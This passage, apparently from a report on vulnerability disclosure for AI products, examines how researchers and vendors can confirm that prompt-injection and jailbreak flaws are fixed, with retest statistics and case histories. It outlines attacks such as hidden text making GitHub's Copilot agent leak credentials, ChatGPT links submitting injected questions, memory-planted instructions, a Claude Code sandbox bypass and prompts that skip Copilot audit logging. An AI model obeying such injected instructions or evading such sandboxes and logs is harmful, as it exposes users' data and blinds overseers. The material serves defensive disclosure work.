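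The P2Patch experiment avoids this problem by counting every attempt, but it tested AI-written patches for conventional software, so its results can't substitute for the missing failure rate.

A better study would begin with every report, published or not, that a vendor had closed as fixed in a given year. Independent testers would draw a random sample and spend the same time on each report, say two working days. They would repeat the original attack first and then try altered versions. For each success, they would record whether it used the same weakness and whether the vendor had changed a filter, the model's training or ordinary code. With 100 reports and a bypass rate of around 40%, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way, which is precise enough to tell an occasional problem from a common one. Comparing types of fix would take a larger sample.

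The study needs a fixed time limit because Nasr and colleagues broke almost every defense they attacked, so a study with no limit on effort might find only that all filters fail. Measuring how many hours a skilled attacker needs before and after the fix would be more useful. A filter that raises that time from two hours to 200 helps users a lot, even if someone eventually beats it, but an increase from two hours to three helps very little.

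Testers would also need to test again after several months, as Brave did with Comet, and to record any fix that still works as unbroken so far. Bounty platforms such as Bugcrowd already hold many of the reports and dates that such a study would need, but only the vendors know what they changed.

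## Whether a researcher can confirm a fix when outputs vary

Researchers can often confirm a fix in ordinary software by repeating the original attack, because the demonstration either works on the patched program or fails. With a hosted AI product, the same attack text may fail one day and work the next, even if nobody has changed anything in between. When an attack fails after a supposed fix, the researcher has to work out whether the vendor stopped it or whether it failed by chance.

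### Why the same input gives different outputs

A language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary. Software then turns the scores into probabilities and usually uses them to draw the next token at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours high-scoring tokens. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives an example with four candidate tokens, in which the top-scoring token has an 87% chance of being drawn at a temperature of 0.5 but only 45% at a temperature of 2.

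In a chat, an unusual random sample may change only the wording. An agent turns its text into actions, so a few different tokens can make it call a different tool. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer support agent that either looks up an order or escalates the case. After that choice, the agent sees different results, and the two runs diverge further. Similarly, when an agent reads an injected instruction, a single token may determine whether it returns to the user's task or starts the attacker's.

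Outputs can differ even at a temperature of zero, where the software always takes the top-scoring token instead of drawing one at random. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* described asking an open model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

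The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. If two tokens have almost equal scores, the rounding difference can reverse their ranking, and the model then continues from a different text. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the processors also matter, and that the problem is especially pronounced in reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps.

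Outputs vary in commercial services too. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports sending thousands of queries to OpenAI's API with fixed seeds, which are numbers meant to make the random draws repeat. The answers still diverged occasionally, mostly at a few token positions. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that regression tests rely on the same input always giving the same output. A regression test that runs an old attack only once may therefore pass by luck.

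Engineers know how to remove the batching effect. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant operations so that batch size no longer affects the results, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the time rose from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option in SGLang, an open-source program for running models, and according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), such programs have begun to adopt the technique. But an outside researcher can't turn the technique on in someone else's product.

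Much of the variation comes from elsewhere in the product. Hydari and Iqbal sort the sources by the layer where they enter, and a tester can do something about most of them:

| Source of variation | Example | What an outside tester can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random sampling | The software draws a less likely token | Repeat the attempt many times |
| Batching and hardware | A busy server adds numbers in a different order | Spread attempts over several days and times of day |
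| Memory and personal settings | The product recalls an earlier chat | Use a new account or switch memory off |
| Connected data and web pages | New messages arrive in the inbox | Use a test mailbox and a web page under the tester's control |
| Routing and model version | The service sends some requests to another model | Record any model name the product displays |

Routing can lead a tester to record the behaviour of the wrong model. For example, a researcher who collected Fable 5's answers automatically might miss the notice that an older model had answered a blocked request.

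### How many failed attempts are enough

If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt and the attempts are independent, *n* attempts will all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If an unfixed attack works half the time, the probability of five failures in a row is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, so five failures are fairly good evidence that something has changed. If it works one time in ten, the probability of even 20 failures in a row is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A researcher who ran 20 attempts on each of eight such unfixed attacks should expect to wrongly call about one of them fixed. Opera's staff had an attack like this, which they could reproduce in only 10% of attempts.

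To plan a retest, a researcher can choose the highest success rate they are willing to miss and work backwards. The usual convention is 95% confidence. It requires enough attempts that, if the true rate were *p*, a clean run would happen at most 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

| Success rate to rule out | Clean attempts needed |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
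| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The rule of three approximates the number of attempts needed as 3/*p*, because for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln 0.05 is close to −3. Equivalently, *n* clean attempts give an upper bound of about 3/*n* on the success rate. That bound is about 10% after 30 clean attempts and about 1% after 300.

The likelihood that the attack has been fixed also depends on how plausible a fix was before the test, so these results don't mean that a fix is 95% likely. Twenty-nine clean attempts are more convincing if the vendor has explained what it changed than if it has said nothing.

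It is hard to run many attempts on a slow product. If each Deep Research report takes half an hour, 29 attempts at Radware's ShadowLeak attack would take over 14 hours, and 299 would take about 150 hours.

Whether such a long test is worthwhile depends on how many people an attacker can reach. An attack that works 1% of the time and arrives in 10,000 inboxes succeeds about 100 times. tianpan.co's *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* (2026) gives the example of an injection that works 8% of the time on an agent handling a million tool calls a day, and counts 80,000 unauthorised transfers. That total unrealistically assumes an attack on every call, but an 8% success rate would be serious even if attackers reached one call in a thousand.

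A single successful attempt is enough to show that the attack still works at least some of the time, however many earlier attempts failed, as long as the researcher can confirm that the data left the product.

It is important to set the number of attempts in advance and report all of them, because a researcher who restarts the count after every success will eventually get 29 failures in a row, even if the attack still works. For an attack that works 10% of the time, getting such a run takes about 200 attempts on average.

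### Attempts that share a cause

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that no attempt affects another. Hosted products can easily violate both assumptions. If a researcher retries in the same chat, the model's input includes its earlier refusal, which it may repeat. A vendor may also have applied a new filter to only half of its accounts. If an account always stays in the same half, 299 attempts from that account don't test the other half.

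When attempts come in groups, statisticians make a rough correction by dividing the total number of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of attempts in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. Suppose a researcher makes 30 attempts in three sessions of ten, with a modest correlation of 0.2. The divisor is 2.8, so the 30 attempts are worth about 11 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from about 10% to about 24%. Spreading the 30 attempts evenly over ten days would be better than making them all in three.

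If a product always gave the same output for the same input, 299 clean attempts with one input would amount to a single observation. The researcher would know for certain how the product handled that exact text in that account, but not how it would behave for a victim with a different name and inbox. To find out, the researcher would need to vary such harmless details deliberately.

If outputs were repeatable, the vendor's engineers could run the same few hundred inputs, with the same seeds, on the product before and after the change. Any difference would then come from the change. An outsider usually can't make this comparison, because the old version is no longer available once the vendor deploys the new one.

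### Comparing results before and after a fix

Researchers often have a few results from before the fix and a few from after it. If an attack worked in five of ten attempts before the fix and two of ten after, the drop is weak evidence of a large improvement.

Fisher's exact test, a standard check, takes the total of seven successes as given and calculates how often chance alone would divide them at least this unevenly between the two sets of ten. There are 77,520 ways to choose which seven of the 20 attempts succeeded. In 13,560 of them, or 17.5%, at least five of the successes fall in the first set. An equally uneven split in the other direction is just as likely, so the two-sided probability is about 35%. That is how often a gap at least this large would appear if the vendor had changed nothing that mattered.

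With 30 attempts before and 30 after, and the same proportions of successes (15 before and six after), the probability falls to about 3%. The smaller test doesn't quite show even that the new rate is below 50%, because at a true rate of 50%, ten attempts would produce two or fewer successes 5.5% of the time.

A comparison can also show that a change helped without showing that the remaining risk is small. If the attack went from five successes in ten attempts to none in ten, Fisher's test would give a p-value of about 0.03, so the change probably had an effect. But ten failed attempts are compatible with a success rate of up to about 26%.

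Mecca, Verna and colleagues (2026) report small before-and-after counts of successful attacks in *SKILLSECURER*. They studied skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that people add to AI agents. An AI system proposed patches for weaknesses it had found in popular public skills. The researchers then attacked five of these skills in an isolated test environment, running each with six models before and after the patch. They counted an attack as successful only if it left a trace in the environment that they could verify independently.

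| Skill | Successful attacks before the patch | After the patch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| B | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| C | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| D | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| E | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| All five | 13 of 30 | 3 of 30 |

These results are good evidence that the patches helped. Ten combinations of skill and model changed, all from success to failure. If the patches had done nothing and each change had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all ten going the same way would have been 1 in 512. This calculation assumes the ten changes are independent, but they are not quite, because the same models appear with several skills.

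The evidence for any single skill is much weaker. Mecca and colleagues write that the patch fully closed skill B, but the result changed for three models, and if those changes were due to chance, all three would still go the same way a quarter of the time. Each of the six runs used a different model, so they don't give an attack success rate for any one model. For skill D, the attack never worked before the patch, so its failure afterwards can't confirm that the patch worked.

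Mecca and colleagues learned more from reading what the agents did. Skill A's patch told the agent to show a warning and wait for the user's agreement, but one model skipped that step. Skill E's patch put a prohibition in the troubleshooting section, and two models carried out the task without reaching it. Both patches therefore depended on the agent reading and obeying text. A researcher who knew that would have good reason to keep testing even after many failed attempts to reproduce the flaw.

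Researchers can sometimes avoid statistical testing by looking for a deterministic control. To check Perplexity's second patch for Comet, for example, a tester could directly ask the agent to open a local file, with no injected text. This test doesn't work if the vendor still allows the action when the user requests it.

### The rate for accepting a report and the rate for closing it

Bounty programmes have rules on how reliable an attack must be before they accept it. For prompt injections that hijack an agent, including ChatGPT's agent and browser products, OpenAI requires the harmful behaviour to be reproducible at least 50% of the time. Its announcement doesn't give the number of attempts needed to show this, and a small number can lead to the wrong decision. If staff tried an attack ten times and required five successes, they would reject an attack that works 60% of the time about one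 time in six, and accept one that works 40% of the time more than a third of the time.

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* calls the threshold "far too high of a burden", since a rare failure can still do great damage. According to tianpan.co, many traditional bounties also ask for 50% reproducibility, but applying this naively to a probabilistic system excludes most of the real findings. In OpenAI's defence, its engineers need to see a flaw before they can repair it, and a public programme has to limit the time it spends on reports that may be flukes. A threshold for paying rewards can reasonably be stricter than a threshold for safety.

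GitHub won't pay for a report that only shows that outside text can influence the output of Copilot, its coding assistant. The researcher has to demonstrate a concrete effect, such as exposing data from another customer's repository. GitHub's rules for Copilot give no minimum success rate, so a rare but serious leak could qualify.

None of these rules specifies how low the rate must fall before a report closes. OpenAI gives no such threshold alongside its 50% rule, and no vendor appears to have published one. Anthropic reported a result of over 99% for its new Fable 5 classifier but did not give a minimum that the classifier had to reach.

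The nearest thing to a published standard for when a flaw counts as closed comes from 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme for flaws in other companies' generative AI. It publishes a model flaw once it decides, "in our sole discretion", that the flaw no longer materially affects mainstream models. The standard sets no numerical threshold, so a researcher can't calculate when a flaw will meet it. For flaws in applications, 0DIN instead allows up to 120 days before publication if the vendor responds, which avoids the question of whether the flaw is fixed.

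Suppose a hijack worked 60% of the time and the vendor's change cuts the rate to 20%. OpenAI's programme would no longer accept the hijack as a new report under its 50% rule, but that rule only determines what the programme pays for. The hijack would still succeed against about 2,000 of 10,000 targeted inboxes. The change counts as remediation under the ISO definition but only as mitigation under CERT/CC's definition, which fits this case better. The original report should stay open unless the researcher and vendor agreed beforehand that 20% was low enough.

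If a vendor closes a report while the attack still sometimes works, the flaw can go unreported, because a second researcher who finds it has no reward to expect and little reason to write it up. Agreeing in advance on a closing rate, the success rate below which the flaw counts as fixed, would prevent this. The rate should depend on the harm and on how easily an attacker can retry. For example, the parties might require no successes in 299 attempts, spread over several accounts and days, for an attack that steals private email, but only 29 attempts for one that adds an advertisement to a summary.

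### Reports that vendors cannot reproduce

Varying outputs make it hard for a vendor to confirm a flaw, just as they make it hard for a researcher to confirm a fix. If an attack works 10% of the time and the vendor's staff try it five times, all five attempts will fail 59% of the time. The staff may then honestly report that they could not reproduce a flaw that does exist.

The security researcher Aonan Guan reported to GitHub that text hidden in a project discussion could make its Copilot coding agent reveal credentials. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), a repost of Guan's own account, says GitHub closed the report as a "known issue" that it had been "unable to reproduce". Those two reasons are hard to reconcile. Guan responded by examining the agent's code rather than by producing more successful attempts. He found a filter that GitHub had written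 to keep credentials out of the agent's reach, which was strong evidence that the leak was unintended.

GitHub reopened the report and, according to The Next Web, paid $500 in March 2026. But in its final reply, GitHub called the problem a "previously identified architectural limitation" and said it was still exploring further restrictions. Guan therefore had no statement that the leak was fixed, even after GitHub resolved the report.

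Evidence from code persuaded GitHub because it didn't depend on how the model behaved on a given day. Researchers can use this kind of evidence only if they can see some of the code, as they could here. For a product that runs entirely on the vendor's servers, they usually have to rely on recordings, logs and counts. Reporting the number of attempts along with the number of successes helps the vendor's staff know how many times to try. If the flaw appeared in 6 of 60 attempts, for example, they can see that five tries are not enough.

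### Test conditions that differ from users' conditions

A retest should measure what happens to an ordinary user, but testing can change how the product treats the researcher. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card*, in describing safeguards against misuse for hacking, states that OpenAI may apply stricter blocking to an account that reaches certain risk thresholds, or suspend or ban it. A researcher who sends 300 jailbreak attempts is likely to look like an attacker. If the product then refuses everything, it may be because the account is restricted, and the same jailbreak might still work for someone with a clean record.

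This is less of a problem when the attack arrives in an email to a test mailbox, since the account's owner asks only for a summary. For jailbreaks, the researcher can mix in harmless requests on similar subjects. If the product starts refusing those too, the later attempts are no longer a fair test. The researcher could also ask the vendor to approve a test account, but that account may run under different rules from a customer's.

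Limits on the number of requests can end a test early. HackerOne's *AI Bug Bounty*, a guide for companies that run bounties on its platform, recommends limits that let researchers probe thoroughly without being blocked. It also advises companies to freeze non-critical updates during testing and to announce emergency changes with a time and a version. This is good advice for retests too. Without it, a researcher limited to 20 attempts a day would need 15 days to make 299, and the vendor may change the product several times in that period, leaving too few attempts on each version for the researcher to conclude much.

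Even a government institute working with the vendor can fail to verify a fix. The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards, but "a configuration issue in the version provided" kept the institute from verifying that the final configuration worked, according to OpenAI's system card. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute said the same. The institute published its evaluation on 30 April 2026, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy.

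OpenAI reports that its final launch configuration blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks that outside testers found in separate campaigns. That is useful evidence, but it doesn't cover the institute's own jailbreak, and OpenAI's description omits the number of attempts. The company also says most results in its system cards come from offline tests, which may not match the live service exactly.

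The institute had expert staff, test requests from OpenAI and early access to the model. An independent researcher has none of these, but one who tests through an ordinary account after launch has the advantage of knowing that some customers use the version being tested.

### What a researcher can publish at the deadline

By the disclosure deadline, a researcher rarely has enough evidence to write "fixed" about a flaw that depends on the model's behaviour. "Not fixed" is justified if the attack has worked again since the vendor's change. If it has only failed, the researcher can publish the counts and what follows from them. For example:

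> Between 3 and 7 March, we tried the original payload 60 times from three paid personal accounts, with memory off and a new chat each time. Two attempts timed out and the other 58 failed. In January, 12 of 20 attempts on the same accounts succeeded. If the March attempts were independent, we can be 95% confident that the success rate on these accounts was below about 5%. The vendor says it has fixed the flaw but has not told us what it changed.

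The dates matter because the statement may stop being true after the next update, and the account type matters because a business customer may have different features or safeguards. Without the January result as a baseline, the 58 failures might only mean that the attack never worked well or that the researcher's test setup was broken. The two time-outs are excluded from the count for the same reason that P2Patch recorded inconclusive attempts separately.

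Results from any altered payloads need a separate count. Adding 50 failures of a weak variant to ten failures of the original would give a reassuringly low upper bound on the success rate, but that bound would apply to neither payload.

Sometimes the result will be weak. If the vendor suspends the account after ten failed attempts to reproduce the flaw, the researcher can report the ten failures, the suspension, and a 95% upper bound of about 26% on the attack's success rate. This is still more informative than "the vendor says the flaw is fixed", and readers can use it to decide whether to keep their email connected to the product.

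The bound can also help the researcher decide how much of the attack to publish. A success rate just under 5% would still mean nearly 500 victims among 10,000 targeted inboxes, so the 58 failures in the example support the claim that the attack has become much less reliable, but they are a poor reason to release a working payload.

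## Whether an unannounced change or a new model version closes a report

A retest shows only how a hosted AI product behaved on the days of the test. The vendor may have changed the product the week before, or may change it the next morning, without telling anyone. If an attack has stopped working and the vendor has announced nothing, there are three separate questions: whether users are still exposed, when their exposure ended, and who knows about it. Marking the report "closed" in a tracker may leave all three unanswered.

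### The arguments for and against silence

Cloud companies used to publish a flaw in a hosted service only if customers had to act on it. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) gives the reasoning that customers with no update to install needed no further information to stay secure. The rules for CVE numbers, which identify flaws in a public catalogue that security teams follow, were similar. According to Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022), a 2019 rule allowed a cloud flaw to receive a number if customers or peers had to act to resolve it.

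Vendors can also argue that notices help attackers, and there is some evidence for this from installed software. *Auto-Update or Inherit the Risk* (Pik, 2026) reviewed two months of release notes for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found more than 30 security fixes. Each entry described what had been broken and in which version, which Pik calls a "roadmap" for attacking older builds. Older builds are common. CyberScoop's *AI's constant patching treadmill can be a security problem* (2026) reports that developers typically wait a week or more before upgrading because new versions are often unstable.

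The argument is much weaker for a hosted product, because nobody is running the old build once the vendor has changed every server. A notice then helps attackers against that product mainly if they can get around the fix or if the old behaviour remains somewhere, and in either case the vendor has little reason to call the report closed. Attackers might still try the same idea on another company's product, but a notice can leave out the details they would need.

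Researchers object that without a notice, nobody outside the vendor can tell when the flaw was fixed, check for past exposure or recognise the flaw if it comes back. They made the same complaint about cloud services before AI products became common. TechTarget reported in 2022 that Tenable had accused Microsoft of lacking transparency over two flaws in its Azure cloud.

Users may also need to act after a fix even when they have nothing to install. UNU (2026) describes a flaw in the consumer version of Copilot that let an attacker plant instructions in the assistant's memory. Users could reliably remove the instructions only by reviewing and resetting the memory themselves, which they were unlikely to do unless someone told them about the flaw. Microsoft published a CVE number for it on 18 August 2026, the day it released the patch.

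Microsoft partly gave up the old practice in June 2024, when it promised to assign CVE numbers to critical cloud flaws even if customers don't have to do anything. Some customers don't want to read such notices, so Microsoft added a column to its security guide that lets them filter by whether they have to act. This largely addresses the worry that more notices would bury the important ones. The Stack's *Microsoft pushes patches for a trio of critical Azure vulnerabilities* describes three notices Microsoft published under this policy.

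### One flaw with several fix dates

In April 2025, a link to ChatGPT's website could contain a question that the site submitted as soon as someone opened the link. An attacker could use such a link to give ChatGPT instructions in the victim's name. Tenable reported the flaw on 15 April, and its *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025) records what happened next.

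By 22 April OpenAI had a fix running for 1% of users, and on 30 April it told Tenable that all users had it. On 6 May Tenable found that the problem persisted. Two days later OpenAI asked Tenable for ideas on fixing it, which suggests that the first fix had reached users but didn't work well enough. OpenAI was still working on the flaw on 7 June.

Tenable reminded OpenAI on 10 July that it would publish on 14 July, 90 days after its report. OpenAI replied the next day that it had improved its check on web addresses and added a protection against automatic submission that uses browser data about where a request came from.

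There is a good reason to release a change to 1% of users first, since a mistake then affects few people. But it gives the fix more than one possible date. Under a rule like Project Zero's, which allows 30 days between a timely fix and publication, the choice of date would have moved publication by almost three months:

| Event taken as the fix | Date of the event | Publication 30 days later |
| --- | --- | --- |
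| Fix reaches 1% of users | 22 April | 22 May |
| OpenAI says everyone has the fix | 30 April | 30 May |
| OpenAI reports the second fix | 11 July | 10 August |

If Tenable had counted the flaw as fixed on either of the first two dates, it would have published while OpenAI was still looking for a fix that worked. The 22 April date was plainly too early, because 99% of users had received nothing. The 30 April date was more plausible, because OpenAI had said that deployment was complete, but Tenable avoided the mistake by testing again six days later. Even the 11 July date depends on OpenAI's word, since Tenable's timeline ends there with no further test.

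If Tenable had treated the flaw as unfixed throughout, it would have published on 14 July, only three days after the second fix. Had it accepted that fix as timely, OpenAI would have had another 27 days, which Tenable could have used for retests.

A staged release can also mislead a careful tester. Suppose a fix has reached 90% of accounts, chosen at random, and a researcher tests three. The chance that all three have the fix is 0.9³, or about 73%, so the researcher would probably conclude that the release was complete while 10% of accounts were still exposed. The researcher needs either many accounts or a statement from the vendor that the release is complete.

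### A report marked "Resolved" but not cleared for publication

Tenable could repeat its attack, but Adam Uzonyi, an independent researcher, was using ChatGPT for ordinary purposes when it gave him what looked like another person's medical information. His *URGENT* (2026), which appeared on the bounty platform Bugcrowd in August, describes how OpenAI's bounty programme handled his reports.

The programme closed the first report as "Not reproducible" and asked for proof of impact, then treated a follow-up as a duplicate. After a further report, it reopened the case, saying an internal review had confirmed the underlying technical issue, which "occurred only in narrow conditions". OpenAI then rated the flaw P1, or critical, paid $2,000 and marked the report "Resolved", which Bugcrowd defines as accepted and fixed.

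But when Uzonyi asked when he could publish, OpenAI said it was still doing post-fix analysis and had not approved disclosure. He could say only that he had submitted a report and received an award. Bugcrowd now lists the report as disclosed, although the text still includes his notice that OpenAI had not approved disclosure.

OpenAI did not confirm that the output was another user's data, or that it contained personal or health information. Uzonyi writes in his abstract that the company confirmed this, but later in the same account he writes that it did not. He could not determine this himself, because a language model can generate a convincing but fake medical record. To find out, someone would have to compare the output with OpenAI's records.

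"Resolved" and "analysis continuing" can both be true, since engineers may have stopped a leak and still be working out how many people it affected. But one label then covers both a repair and an unfinished investigation. Uzonyi's chronology gives no date for the repair, and he never learned what OpenAI had changed. He suggests two possible causes, a mix-up in stored intermediate results or a failure to keep users' uploaded files apart, and an outsider would have to test for each differently.

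The first closure is more worrying because, if Uzonyi had accepted "Not reproducible", the report would have stayed closed even though nobody had fixed anything. He recommends that vendors check such output against their own records before closing a report, which seems right for a leak that occurs only in narrow conditions.

### Copilot's missing log entries

Fixing a flaw may not undo the damage it has already done. Companies that use Microsoft 365 Copilot rely on an audit log to see who has read which files, for example when they suspect that a departing employee took documents to a competitor. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security training company Pistachio, noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without recording that it had read it. He could produce this gap on purpose by phrasing his request a certain way, according to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke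 Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. He had first come across it by accident, so other customers' logs probably had gaps too.

Korman reported the flaw at once. On 7 July Microsoft changed the report's status to "reproducing". By 10 July the status hadn't changed, but Copilot was behaving differently. Korman worried that Microsoft would tell him it couldn't reproduce a flaw it had already repaired. When he asked what was going on, Microsoft moved the report to "develop" without explaining. On 2 August it told him that a full fix would arrive on 17 August and that he could publish the day after.

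An outsider would have had trouble dating this fix. Korman's tests placed a change between 4 and 10 July, but Microsoft's date for the full fix was more than five weeks later. If he had relied on his tests alone, he might have published in July, while some of the weakness remained.

Microsoft did not plan to tell its customers about the flaw. By Korman's account, it first said that it gives CVE numbers only when customers have to act. Korman replied with a link to Microsoft's 2024 policy, and Microsoft answered that the policy did not apply because it had rated the flaw "important" rather than "critical". On a call on 14 August, it confirmed that it would not disclose the flaw. heise's *AI assistant* (2025) also reports that Microsoft informed neither the affected customers nor the public.

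Korman concedes that the second reason fits Microsoft's policy, but he thinks the policy is wrong. As Microsoft itself summarises the CVE rules, a flaw should get a number if it could cause significant harm *or* requires "action or risk assessment" by others. A hospital or bank that depends on the log has a risk to assess. The August fix could make later entries reliable, but anyone investigating a June incident would still need to know that the log might be incomplete.

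Microsoft's argument for silence was also weak here because attackers could already have known about the logging problem. According to heise, Michael Bargury, a co-founder of Zenity, had demonstrated it at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024. A notice would have informed the customers who had not heard his talk.

### Dating a silent fix in installed software

Claude Code is a useful comparison because it runs on the user's own machine and every release has a number. Its network sandbox is meant to let the agent contact only approved servers. Aonan Guan, who had also reported the credential leak in GitHub's Copilot agent, found that a specially formed server name could pass the sandbox's check but lead to an unapproved server.

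SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* reports conflicting accounts of when the flaw was fixed. Anthropic says it added the fix to a public code repository on 27 March 2026 and shipped it in version 2.1.88 on 31 March, before Guan reported the flaw on 3 April. Anthropic marked his report as a duplicate. Guan says the flaw was present until version 2.1.90. He also complains that Anthropic gave it no CVE number and did not mention it in the release notes.

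Anyone with copies of these versions can check who is right by testing the flaw on each. Pik's team at Backslash Security similarly reproduced several other Claude Code flaws on older builds in an isolated lab. The sandbox became generally available on 20 October 2025, so Anthropic's date gives an exposure of 162 days. Users who recorded which versions they installed can work out how much of that period applies to them. ChatGPT users cannot do the same for the link flaw, because OpenAI replaced the old behaviour on its servers.

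Users can't tell from a version number that they ought to update, though. Pik points out that the people most at risk are often careful users who delay a new version until they have checked it. Even a public notice can fail to reach them. An earlier flaw in the same sandbox, which Anthropic fixed in November 2025, got a CVE number, but it was for a software library inside Claude Code, and Guan doubts that most Claude Code users know the library by name.

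### When a new model makes the attack fail

A vendor may also replace the model for reasons unrelated to the report. If the reported attack then fails, the new model may be more resistant, or it may just respond differently to that wording. Researchers often tune a payload to one model. Radware's researchers, for example, rewrote their ShadowLeak email several times before it worked reliably. A payload tuned that closely can fail on a new model even if a reworded version would succeed.

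To tell the two apart, a researcher has to adapt the attack to the new model and spend about as much effort as on the original. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) describes such an experiment on four generations of Google's Gemma models, with attacks developed separately against each model and also replayed on the others. Resistance did not rise steadily from one generation to the next, although three runs per model are too few for a firm statistical comparison of any two models.

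Other tests also show that a newer model is not reliably safer. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared nine models with their predecessors on the same 40 scenarios, and four of the nine did worse. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, found that two kinds of automated jailbreak worked on Fable 5.1 in 8.19% of attempts, compared with 2.72% for Fable 5. He used a different attacking model for the later tests, which may explain part of the difference.

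Replacing the model also can't repair a mistake in the application around it. Tenable's *HackedGPT* (2025) reports that several attacks developed mostly on GPT-4o still worked after OpenAI launched GPT-5. One relied on ChatGPT treating links through Bing as safe, a check separate from the model. GPT-4o was also still available to users who preferred it, so if the attacks had failed on GPT-5, closing a report on that basis would have left those users exposed.

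Older models can remain in use through an API, the interface that other companies' software uses to reach them. A researcher who tests only the vendor's chat website learns nothing about that software, which may have different filters and tools. Even a test through the API may reach a different version from the one requested. According to *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to version 3.8 on 8 October 2026. It announced the change on its website, but the model's responses contained no notice of it. A researcher who repeated an attack under the old model name the next day would have been testing the new model.

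*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that offer their own models through an API. All nine gave their versions dated or numbered names, but only two published a central list of which version each general name currently referred to. DeepSeek, for instance, has used one name since May 2024 while upgrading the model behind it several times. None of the nine published enough for an outsider to verify that the model on offer was the one described in the company's safety documents.

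Choosing a dated model version doesn't fully prevent unannounced changes, because the vendor can still change a filter, the system prompt or the routing of requests while the model stays the same. An attack could therefore stop working, and later work again, without any change in the model name.

Outsiders can sometimes detect that something has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 API services over more than four months. The method requests a single token, records the probabilities the model assigned to it and its alternatives, and compares one set of 24 samples with the next. The checks found 37 suspected changes. Two of the companies concerned said they couldn't share details, and one added that it makes changes regularly.

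This method could help a researcher date a silent change to within a day or so, but only for services that reveal these probabilities. It can't identify the change as a security fix. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models whose weights anyone can download, so the method has shown less about closed products such as ChatGPT.

### A fix that came undone

Copilot Studio, Microsoft's hosted tool for building AI agents, had a documented regression in 2025. Datadog's *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that the tool failed to log four kinds of administrative change. Someone with permission to edit an agent could remove its login requirement, turn off the recording of its conversations and publish the result without leaving the expected log entries.

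Datadog, a monitoring and security company, reported the logging gap on 2 September 2025. Microsoft reproduced it, rated it "important" and restored the logging by 5 October. Datadog retested and confirmed on 15 October that all four events were appearing. On 13 November, Datadog reported that two of them were missing again.

Microsoft said in December that it was developing a further fix. By mid-January one of the two events was sometimes appearing. On 2 March 2026 Microsoft told Datadog that its engineers could not reproduce the problem. Datadog published eight days later and described the problem as unresolved.

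Datadog had sent Microsoft a draft of its post in September. If it had published after the successful retest in October, its readers would have learned that the flaw was fixed, and Datadog might have had no reason to look again. The regression also suggests that fixes can be hard to confirm even when the randomness of language models isn't the cause, because these log entries record ordinary changes to settings.

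A regression is often hard to tell from a fix that never fully worked. Embrace The Red's *Google AI Studio* describes how private data could again leak through images after Google had dealt with an earlier leak. Rehberger called it "a regression or bypass", but noted that the behaviour he found might have existed all along. Google fixed it quickly, so the distinction mattered little to users, but the vendor's engineers need to know whether to look for a recent change or a gap in the original fix.

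Well-documented examples of a model update reviving a specific attack are harder to find. The researcher whose "resolved" Claude jailbreaks worked again may have found one, but he could not rule out the other explanations. There is good indirect evidence that an update could have this effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same API model name. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

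### Terms on which each side could accept a silent change

A researcher could reasonably consider a report closed after an unannounced change if the vendor privately supplied what a notice would have contained: when the change reached the last user, which products and model versions it covers, and whether it is a filter, a change to the model or a restriction in code. The researcher's own retests would also have to show that the attack no longer works, with enough attempts to catch one that succeeds only sometimes. The researcher would also need permission to publish the dates, because without them users could not check whether they had been exposed.

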